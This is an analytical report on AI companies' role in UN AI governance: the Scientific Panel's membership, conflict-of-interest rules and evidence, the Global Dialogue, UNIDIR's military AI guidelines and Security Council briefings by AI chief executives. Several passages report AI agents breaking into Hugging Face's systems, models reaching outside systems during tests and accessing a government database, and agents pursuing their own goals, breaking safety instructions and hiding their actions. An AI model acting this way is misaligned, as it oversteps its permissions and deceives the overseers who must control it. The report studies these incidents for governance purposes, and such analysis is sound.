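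AI companies helped design the UN's civilian AI bodies from the start. Chemical manufacturers, by contrast, only began meeting regularly with the Geneva negotiators in 1987, seven years into systematic work on a chemical weapons ban.

The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), argued that the world could not leave AI to markets alone, but where it dealt with companies, it mostly called for their help. It proposed an exchange where standards bodies, technology firms and civil society would compare technical standards, and a global fund that could take public and private contributions. It did not recommend an international agency with powers over developers, although it said one might become necessary if the risks grew. Members from companies may have preferred to have no such agency, but few governments were asking for one either.

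Two of the group's proposals became the Panel and the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the group gave policy advice to the Secretary-General for a limited time, while the Panel is a standing body that assesses the science. The Panel answers to the General Assembly, whose member states created it and wrote its terms.

### What Resolution 79/325 says about companies

The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), mentions the private sector by name only once, in a paragraph where the Assembly asks for money. Several other provisions still affect companies.

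Panel members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so a Meta employee who signs the Panel's report does not commit Meta to anything. As UN experts on mission, members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. A member could keep that promise and still have a conflict of interest, for example by owning shares in an AI developer.

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal ones, when they are nominated, and to keep doing so if the Assembly appoints them. It does not specify who reviews the disclosures, whether the public may see them or what happens once a conflict is disclosed. For example, a member who owns shares in a company whose model the Panel is discussing must declare them, but the resolution doesn't require the member to sell the shares or leave the discussion.

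No more than two of the Panel's 40 members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The rule doesn't cap the total number of members from industry, so 20 companies could fill every seat with two employees each if the appointments met the other criteria.

The Panel may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. A company's safety researchers can brief the Panel without the accreditation that Microsoft needed for the cyber talks, and no government can object beforehand. But the resolution does not require the Panel to publish who it consults or what they say.

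While states were still negotiating, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a more formal arrangement. It recommended an industry advisory council with members from large developers, smaller firms and companies that use AI, and a second council for civil society. It also recommended limiting each working group to three experts with ties to industry. States included neither the councils nor the limit in the resolution. An industry council might have become a lobbying platform, but outsiders would at least have known who was on it.

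The resolution encourages companies, foundations and governments to support both bodies through voluntary contributions, which must be made public. It does not limit the size of contributions or exclude any donors, so an AI developer could help pay for a panel that assesses its products. The resolution also directs the Secretary-General to support the bodies "within existing resources", which makes outside money harder to refuse.

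Both bodies must stay out of military matters. If a company sells the same model to hospitals and an army, the Panel may study only the civilian use. Companies have briefed governments on AI and international security in other UN meetings.

The resolution gives the Panel no right to company data. The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research. A chemical plant that makes enough thiodiglycol has to report to its government and admit inspectors, but an AI developer that has tested whether its model could help someone make a pathogen can keep the results to itself. A developer that does share them gets little protection, because the resolution has no equivalent of the OPCW's confidentiality annex.

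### Company employees on the Panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Guterres recommended 40 of them for the 40 seats, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Most work at universities or research institutes. The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* list eight people with current company posts:

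| Company | Member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Ethiopia) | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Google DeepMind | Joëlle Barral (France) | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Meta | Maximilian Nickel (Germany) | Research director |
| Salesforce | Silvio Savarese (Italy) | Chief scientist |
| Sberbank | Andrei Neznamov (Russia) | Managing director of Human-Centric AI |
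| Multiverse Computing | Román Orús (Spain) | Co-founder and CSO |
| CoastGIS | Awa Bousso Dramé (Cabo Verde) | Chief executive |
| Ghamut | Tuka Alhanai (United Arab Emirates) | Founding partner |

The eight make up a fifth of the Panel, though some of them also hold university posts. The figure would be higher if it included members with other business ties. Vukosi Marivate co-founded the African company Lelapa AI, Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and co-chair Maria Ressa co-founded the news company Rappler. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now runs a Chinese research laboratory.

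Four of the eight work for American companies, but none is on the Panel as an American. The two members from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are professors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable AI models, have no employees on the Panel. The advisory body had included people from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the initiative but was concerned that an expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. The only Russian member is Neznamov, who chairs his country's AI ethics commission and works for Sberbank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state. A rule that separated independence from governments and independence from companies would therefore be hard to apply to him.

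Company researchers are useful to the Panel because they know how developers train and test large models, and much of that knowledge never appears in journals. But their employment contracts may forbid them from revealing important unpublished results, and those contracts still apply when the UN appoints them in a personal capacity.

### How the Panel used companies' evidence

The Panel first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write its preliminary report. It held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. In the report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its main difficulty, which is that developers largely design the safety tests for their own products and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Leading companies hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds,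 but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Without independent assessment of the kind used for medicines and aircraft, the report says, confidence in safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

Companies can supply or withhold so much because they develop most notable AI models. According to the report, which cites Stanford University's AI Index, 91 percent of these models in 2025 came from the private sector. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of the models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13.

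The Panel had to rely on companies' evidence too. Its discussion of AI and hacking draws mainly on pages published by Anthropic and by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It describes what Anthropic's Mythos model and similar systems found:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data
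- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing it
- enough flaws in Firefox for Mozilla to fix 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Some of this evidence is easier to check than the rest. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Firefox are open-source programs, so once a flaw has been repaired, other engineers can compare the old code with the new. Mozilla's figures also came from a user of the model rather than its maker, although Mozilla had worked with it before most others could. (The report calls the increase in Firefox fixes 1,000 percent, but its own figures imply more than 1,300 percent.)

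The report also says that the newest models succeeded on 83.1 percent of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, up from 66.6 percent for earlier models. The new score may well be right, but few outsiders could have confirmed it because the developers had given only selected partners access to the new models.

Missing company data may matter most in biology. The Panel says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but it considers the extent of the danger poorly understood. AI developers run their own tests for this danger. The Panel can read what they publish and ask for more, but the developers can refuse. The Panel also regards military aspects of chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate. It can therefore examine a terrorist's use of a chatbot but not a government's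 weapons programme, even if both use the same model.

In September 2026 the Panel went further and assessed an incident at named companies. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Panel's first thematic brief, released before the final UN edit, concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. More seriously, it found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's other co-chair, said the conditions for losing control had come together in a real system and not just a laboratory.

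The Panel published this within months, without waiting for any government to ask. The chemical weapons treaty has nothing comparable, since OPCW inspectors report on companies to governments in confidence. But the Panel had no right to see OpenAI's logs, whereas OPCW inspectors can ask to see a plant's records. The Panel could use only what the companies and others had published or were willing to share.

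OpenAI would also have had reason to hesitate before sharing more. Google DeepMind and Meta, which compete with OpenAI, have employees on the Panel, and so does Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. States can strike an inspector with ties to a rival firm from the OPCW's list, but Resolution 79/325 gives companies no similar way to keep their data from a competitor's employee. It also does not require Panel members who work for companies to recuse themselves when the Panel discusses their employer's rival or business partner.

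### Is the Panel independent enough?

On 8 July 2026, two days after the Panel presented its report in Geneva, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed criticism, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They wrote that they had no evidence that companies or governments had captured the Panel, but complained that readers could not tell whether this had happened.

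The Umeå researchers began with the Panel's funding. The preliminary report acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation created by eBay's founder, and says the Panel could not have done its work without it. It does not say how much each gave, what conditions they attached or how much of the support was in kind. No AI company is listed, but the researchers found it awkward that a panel warning about the power of rich countries and technology firms depended on three rich governments and money made in technology.

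The report doesn't include declarations of members' interests either. The UN's website shows that one member works for Salesforce, but not whether another member owns Salesforce shares or advises the company for a fee.

Tucker and colleagues also accused the Panel of inconsistency for criticising developers' self-assessment and then using so much evidence from developers or groups close to them. The accusation is fair where the Panel repeated figures without explaining how far outsiders had checked them. But a report that excluded all company evidence would have contained little about the most capable models. It would be better to label each figure with who produced it and whether anyone else could repeat the test.

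Their criticism of the Panel's priorities is less convincing. They argued that the report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matched some prominent members' research interests, and covered harms that existing systems already cause in much less depth. In fact, the report has long passages on neglected languages, sexual deepfakes, children and jobs. But it does not explain how the Panel chose its subjects or settled disagreements, so the researchers were right to ask for a published method.

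The UN's general answer is that members serve as individuals, must disclose their interests and have a secretariat that does not direct their scientific work. It also says the Panel's findings don't need UN review or approval. That largely answers one of the critics' questions, which was whether governments might filter the Panel's work as they do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. On paper, the AI Panel is freer from governments than the IPCC.

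The Panel's secretariat is still a sensitive matter. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which also works on AI policy, coordinates it. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that states had been unwilling to give the office this job and had wanted to draw on several UN agencies. People from other agencies do take part, and the staff who help with drafting report to the Panel on content. The Umeå researchers want a firmer separation.

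The dispute over disclosure is harder to settle because other scientific bodies handle disclosure differently. The entries below for the first, third and fourth bodies come from the Umeå researchers' comparison, and those for the EU's AI panel come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes individual forms in a searchable database |
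| EU scientific panel on AI | Each expert makes a public declaration, and the EU's AI Office has to manage conflicts |
| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| UN Scientific Panel on AI | Members disclose at nomination and afterwards; its first report includes no individual declarations |

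The Umeå researchers prefer the first approach. They also want a standing committee with rules on when members must step aside, because publishing a conflict of interest does not remove it. The IPCC's system is confidential, but it has an advantage over what Resolution 79/325 requires because a committee, and not just the expert, considers whether an interest matters.

EU law bars the medicines agency's experts from having interests in the drug industry that could affect their impartiality, even if they disclose them. A similar rule at the UN would probably exclude most or all of the eight panel members with company posts. That seems too strict for a panel that summarises research and does not decide whether a product can go on sale. A narrower rule would let a Google researcher work on AI in healthcare but not draft a passage about Google's models.

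Oweke says the resolution contains no such rules because of how the AI negotiations went. Governments could not agree on a full set of principles and settled for vague wording, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, by contrast, all the member states decide together on conflicts of interest and other procedures. The Panel could now adopt stricter rules for itself without asking the Assembly to reopen the resolution.

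Some of the critics had connections of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, had received grants from the Omidyar Network. Short notes at the end of the article disclosed both facts. So many experts in this field have links to funders that it would be difficult to recruit 40 qualified people with no ties, but publishing those ties takes very little effort.

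### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, just before an AI trade fair and conference run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue. López also chairs the UN's cybersecurity talks.

Reports of attendance vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the total above 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries, at least 60 ministers, and representatives of over 1,000 outside organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says that all 193 UN members sat at the same table as companies and civil society, but apparently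 not all of them attended, although all were invited.

Resolution 79/325 opens the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders" and contains no procedure for a state to block an applicant, so companies did not face the kind of veto Russia had used in the cyber talks. People registered through a UN website, with a separate form for those who wanted to speak, and a joint secretariat dealt with late requests case by case. This gave UN staff more influence over who took part and individual governments less.

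Companies could contribute before the meeting. The UN invited them to send written submissions, along with governments, academics and civil society. It set up one web page for all the submissions and another for insights drawn from them, so outsiders could compare what a company had asked for with what the co-chairs later wrote. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the organisers also held six months of regional, thematic and online consultations.

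A company could also apply to help run a discussion. The co-chairs invited states and outside organisations to express interest in co-chairing sessions on the Dialogue's four themes, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Outside organisations have no such role in the cyber talks.

The third way was to speak in the main hall, where time was short. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* listed a two-hour high-level session for governments, then a one-hour session with everyone else. Companies shared that hour with universities, campaigners and technical bodies. At three minutes each, about 20 people could have spoken, while more than 1,000 outside organisations attended. The event's home page featured five people, all politicians, diplomats or UN officials, and added in one line that private-sector AI leaders would also attend.

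The meeting ended without a negotiated agreement, as the resolution intended, and the co-chairs wrote a summary instead. According to CADE, the summary's recurring themes included closing the gap in access to AI, building countries' skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and involving companies and others in governance. A summary like this can show which concerns many participants shared, but it doesn't oblige any government to pass a law or any company to publish a safety test.

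AI developers issued no joint statement at the Dialogue like the one the chemical industry issued in Canberra in 1989, even though many more people attended and the organisers had held months of consultations.

### What governments, businesses and campaigners want

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. In September 2025, a month after the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, the Trump administration had already rejected the governance of AI by international bodies.

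The Panel sets no rules, so the American objection covers more than the Panel can do. Four employees of American companies joined the Panel anyway. But the objection makes any stronger UN arrangement much less likely. The Panel reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, so an agreement without the country would leave out most of the industry.

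The US government does not object to controlling AI companies as such. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and lifted the order after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise this as a discretionary decision that followed no statutory process. The UN's civilian AI bodies have no comparable power over a company's products. The Panel can only write about them, and the other governments at the Dialogue can only discuss them.

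Developing countries have mostly asked for access to the technology and a voice in decisions about it. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China called capacity-building a "core issue" for its work, and Iran said that the voice of developing countries "must be heard". Britain and the EU stressed scientific quality and independence instead. The resolution addresses both concerns. The subjects it lists for the Dialogue include access to AI applications and high-performance computing, but companies own these, so governments would have to buy them or persuade the companies to share them.

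The Panel's report supports the developing countries' complaint. It cites UN figures showing that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance, and that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. A government that relies on a foreign company's model may have little control over the model's safeguards or how well it works in local languages. If the developer sends someone who can answer questions, such a government may have a rare chance to question it directly during the two days in Geneva.

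Business groups generally accept international discussion of AI, but they want companies to be involved and rules to be compatible across borders. The International Chamber of Commerce, which has observer status at the General Assembly, favours a mix of regulation, technical standards and industry's own codes. Exporters at the Wiesbaden conferences made a similar request for compatible rules.

Civil society groups want more influence over the next Dialogue. After the Geneva meeting, several coalitions endorsed Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which recommends a more inclusive process based on human rights. Some groups work with companies directly. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a session held in Geneva straight after the Dialogue. The participants came from civil society, universities,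 industry and international organisations, and many were from developing countries. A small organisation can influence a meeting like this more easily than a ministerial session, but governments learn of the conclusions only if someone passes them on.

### New York in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. In November 2026 its new co-chairs were working on a roadmap for the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The paper urged them to use the Panel's work.

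Resolution 79/325 asks the new co-chairs to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The co-chairs must take outside contributions into account, but companies will have a weaker position at this stage because only governments will negotiate the text. A company that wants to change the text will probably have to work through a friendly delegation, as companies did in the chemical weapons talks. American developers may find this harder if their government stays hostile to the process.

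The Panel's preliminary report calls for governments, scientists and the developers of the most advanced models to hold continuing, structured talks, more regular than a yearly meeting. It describes existing venues, such as the international AI summits and the companies' own Frontier Model Forum, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and names a UN platform open to all countries as one promising option. Participation would be voluntary for developers. They might join to avoid differing national rules or to hear what governments are planning, but the proposal would not oblige them to share unpublished test results.

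The common understandings will contribute to the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue. The UN calls the Panel a standing mechanism, but the resolution lets the Assembly use that review to decide whether the two bodies continue and on what terms. States could then add rules on disclosure, funding or access to company data, or leave the gaps as they are.

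## Companies in UN work on military AI and international security

Resolution 79/325 limits the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military matters, so governments discuss military AI mainly in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and in the Security Council. Companies take part mostly as guests and advisers, and none of this work has yet placed a legal duty on them.

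### From autonomous weapons to military AI

Until 2023, according to SIPRI, governments discussing military AI focused mostly on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, and decide by consensus. Companies have no seats in the talks, so their engineers normally attend with a national delegation or an admitted organisation.

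The best-known contribution from companies is a letter sent to the treaty's members in August 2017. In it, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Elon Musk of Tesla and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, warned about autonomous weapons and offered their engineers' technical advice. They said they felt responsible because others could turn their technology into such weapons. The signatories represented only themselves and their firms, unlike the trade associations in Canberra in 1989, which could represent most of the world's chemical production.

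The General Assembly took up military AI more broadly in December 2024 with Resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace* (UN General Assembly, 2024). The resolution addresses states, but it affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, including design and maintenance, where companies do much of the work. It also allowed companies and other outside organisations to send their views to the Secretary-General. The later Resolution 80/58 provided for an informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. UNIDIR scheduled a conference on AI and security alongside this exchange, on 18 and 19 June, and lists industry leaders among the participants (UNIDIR, 2026).

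### UNIDIR's guidelines for companies

UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024) notes that the Secretary-General had called for industry to help develop norms on military AI. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office, OHCHR, are now working on guidelines for companies in this field. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes a planned set of voluntary principles and practical advice. These should also help governments decide what to expect from suppliers when they buy military AI systems.

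UNIDIR wants the guidelines to cover a system's whole life, from design, data and testing to maintenance and support after delivery. Its description of them does not yet include specific requirements for any stage. The guidelines will draw on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies are already expected to look for harm that their products or business partners may cause.

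Suppose a company sells software that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. During design, it has to decide whether to show the operator how uncertain the software is about a match. During testing, it could use footage from landscapes and seasons missing from the training data. When selling the software, it could tell the buyer where the software failed, or refuse a customer who seems likely to misuse it. After delivery, an update that makes the software better at recognising tanks might make it worse at recognising ambulances, so someone has to test it again. Good guidelines would specify what evidence the buyer should receive at each stage, and who has to act if the software does worse in the field than in tests.

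UNIDIR launched the project in A Coruña, Spain, alongside the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held on 4 and 5 February 2026. Governments run the REAIM summits outside the UN, though UNIDIR has advised the hosts. Before the launch, UNIDIR and OHCHR held a closed-door meeting with industry representatives attending the summit and with Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, which were already helping with the framework. According to UNIDIR (2026), they discussed how people might misuse military AI, where testing and other assurances fall short, and whether the framework was useful at this point. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it.

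A contractor may be more willing to admit a failed test in a meeting like this. But outsiders can't find out which companies asked for stricter or weaker guidelines. UNIDIR publicly names only the same three contributors and says some others chose not to be listed.

Microsoft has an unusually large role. UNIDIR set up its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in partnership with the company, according to Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*, and Microsoft also helps fund the institute's cybersecurity work. The company's engineers probably know more than most diplomats about testing large AI systems. But Microsoft is helping to write guidelines for its own industry, and governments could judge them better if they knew which parts the company had proposed.

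Governments may have more influence over suppliers as customers than as diplomats. At the summit, UNIDIR also published *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a report on regional consultations held in 2025. It includes the results of an exercise on which assurances matter most when a government buys different kinds of military AI. An army could write such assurances into a contract and refuse to pay a supplier that failed to provide them, which would make a voluntary guideline binding for that sale.

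In June 2026 UNIDIR still described the framework as in development and was looking for collaborators, and no final version appears to have come out by late 2026. Companies can contribute without committing to the guidelines or even endorsing them. UNIDIR's description includes no body to monitor companies, no duty to report and no procedure for complaints. A company could therefore help write the guidelines, advertise its role, and then ignore them without any penalty from the UN.

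### Three chief executives at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the heads of three AI companies briefed the Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in person, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face joined by video. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Scientific Panel, also briefed the members.

This was a formal session of the Council. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as a ministerial-level briefing that France convened as Council president and that its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired. Briefings are one of the Council's formats for formal meetings. The United States had convened the same kind of briefing on AI in December 2024, which the United Nations transcript records as the Council's 9,821st meeting. The Council also holds informal discussions, including one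 on 2 September 2026 about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

Companies can take part in Security Council meetings more easily than in the UN's cyber talks if a government invites them. The Council's rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to provide information. If a member objects, the Council can still approve the invitation with nine of its 15 votes. Permanent members can't veto such procedural decisions, so no single government can keep a company out.

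France argued that AI was a matter for the Security Council because it makes dual-use expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. Incidents that summer supported this argument. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents during the five-day attack on its systems in July. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its own models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

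Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each executive proposed:

| Subject | Altman (OpenAI) | Amodei (Anthropic) | Delangue (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | For measuring capabilities and assessing risks | For testing models for misuse and loss of control | For monitoring and disclosing incidents |
| Incident reporting | Fast, accurate reports and a way to classify incidents | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Compulsory sharing of full agent traces |
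| Verification | Companies should have strong evidence of safety before building a system | States should be able to assess models and check that commitments are kept | No separate proposal reported |
| Openness | Secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts | No separate proposal reported | More open-source tools, and less development entirely behind closed doors |

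All three wanted common standards and better reporting of incidents, but they differed on who should see the details. Delangue wanted developers to share agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, to help the global community. Altman wanted secure channels that would carry warnings about new weaknesses to a narrower group. A full trace of a break-in can help defenders recognise the next one, but it can also show attackers how to get in if nobody has repaired the flaw, and it may contain customers' private data.

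Each company's position also suits its business. Hugging Face hosts open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models they keep closed. The July attack had hit Delangue's company, which gave him another reason to ask for traces. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but governments should not treat the executives as neutral advisers on openness.

The executives also disagreed about how to describe the danger. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI (Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). Delangue objected to fear-based accounts of AI and to science-fiction imagery. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries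 and everyone else.

Amodei gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support. On its own, such a ban would add little for members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids them to develop these weapons by any method. His proposal on evaluation and verification could change more, because governments now see mostly the test results that developers choose to share. Governments would first have to agree on who could examine a company's models and how to protect its secrets.

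### Earlier company briefings

Anthropic had also sent one of its founders, Jack Clark, to speak at the Council's first formal meeting on AI, which Britain convened in July 2023. Clark told members that they could not trust a handful of large technology companies to guarantee the safety of their systems. *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (Lederer, 2023) reports that he called for better ways to test AI for dangerous capabilities, misuse and safety flaws.

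Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke at the second formal meeting, in December 2024. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists no company executives among the expected speakers for the next large debate, in September 2025. It names Secretary-General António Guterres, Bengio, and Yejin Choi of Stanford University.

Companies were therefore much more prominent at the 2026 meeting, where they gave three of the four briefings. The executives also had actual incidents to discuss, while Clark had mostly warned about what might happen. But Amodei asked for common safety tests, much as Clark had three years earlier, so repeated briefings had not been enough to get governments to agree on them.

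### What the briefings are worth

The Council needs this kind of expertise. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council has no structured access to technical advice on the risks of AI and no regular way to use the work of other UN bodies. Small states on the Council may have no other chance to question the head of a leading AI developer. A briefing also puts companies' promises on the public record, where governments and journalists can compare them with what the companies do.

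Executives choose what to tell the Council. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Council has no procedure requiring a company to report such a case. If an executive avoids a diplomat's question, the company also has no duty to answer it later. By contrast, OPCW inspectors can report questions left unanswered at a chemical plant.

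Bengio gave members an account from outside the companies. He said the companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks but had no convincing technical solutions. He also said competition did not force them to keep going and they could slow down if they chose to. Altman agreed that OpenAI was not locked in a race, and both he and Amodei said their companies would slow down when safety required it. Yet ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for slower progress. The releases don't prove that either company broke its promise, because each had left itself to judge when a slowdown was necessary.

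Sales to armed forces create another conflict of interest. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. A supplier may understand military uses better than an outside expert, but it also has a reason not to propose limits that would reduce its sales. The proposals in Xinhua's account concern testing, incidents and misuse, and none would restrict what a company may sell to an army. Other speakers at the UN that week discussed weapons. Guterres warned of "killer robots", and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said AI might soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield.

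### What followed the September meeting

The meeting does not appear to have led to any Council decision, such as a resolution or a request for a follow-up report. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a single set of global safety standards. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or create new global governance. According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency, Russia wanted each country to decide on its own controls and any dialogue to be between governments. As permanent members, the United States and Russia could each veto a resolution.

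The closest thing to progress on the executives' proposals came from outside the Council. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow agreement between the United States and China on AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said before the executives spoke that the two countries were discussing a notification system, so the executives did not start this effort.

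## Which lessons carry over to AI bodies

Companies took part in all eight processes below, but only the Chemical Weapons Convention put international inspectors inside their plants.

| Case | Who got in | What companies supplied | What protected their secrets | Who could hold them to account | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Large manufacturers, through trade associations | Advice, plants for trials, political support | Treaty annex and managed access | National authorities; the OPCW, through states | Treaty with about 200 industry inspections a year |
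| Biological protocol, 1995–2001 | Mainly American drug companies | Advice and objections | Draft rules that never took effect | Nobody, since the protocol failed | No inspections |
| Gene synthesis screening | DNA suppliers, which wrote the rules | Staff, software, order checks | Companies' own arrangements | Their consortium, by expulsion | Wide but uneven screening |
| Resolution 1540 | Exporters, mostly after adoption | Customer checks, advice | National law | National authorities | Duties on all states, uneven controls |
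| Drug precursor control | Manufacturers and traders | Reports of suspicious orders | Notice system closed to competitors | National authorities | Some stopped shipments; traffickers switch chemicals |
| UN cyber talks | Few companies, subject to a one-state veto | Papers, knowledge of attacks | No special rule | Nobody at the UN | Voluntary norms |
| Civilian AI bodies | Employees as individuals; open registration for the Dialogue | Expertise, published test results | No special rule | Nobody at the UN | Reports and a summary |
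| Military AI and the Security Council | Invited executives and advisers | Briefings, advice | Some closed meetings | Nobody at the UN | Guidelines in progress, no Council decision |

The chemical treaty is an appealing model for AI, but it is hard to say how much each of several factors contributed to its success. Companies got involved before the text was final, hosted trial inspections, got written protection for their secrets and had a commercial reason to want the treaty. All of this happened together, while the Cold War was ending.

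*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five security arrangements: the chemical and biological treaties, the nuclear inspection agency IAEA, the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, its own technical experts and benefits for the states that join. They also consider the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections crucial to its success, although no state has ever requested one. The threat of an inspection may still have deterred some cheating.

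### Consulting companies before the text is fixed

Chemical manufacturers helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention while it was being drafted, but exporters got their first global conference only years after Resolution 1540 was adopted.

Early access can also give companies time to weaken an agreement. American drug companies pressed for lighter inspections under the proposed biological weapons protocol, and the US government then rejected the protocol partly because it was weak. AI companies helped design the UN's civilian AI bodies, which have no right to company data.

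Submissions from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms, show the kinds of input early consultation can bring. Before the first Global Dialogue, CCIA (2026) asked the organisers to concentrate on practical results and invite written submissions. CCIA (2024) had earlier told the UN's advisory body that disclosing datasets and algorithms would reveal how a company developed a model but not necessarily how the model worked in practice. It also called rigid rules premature. Engineers outside the industry can test the claim about disclosure, but the claim about rules is a political judgement by an interested party.

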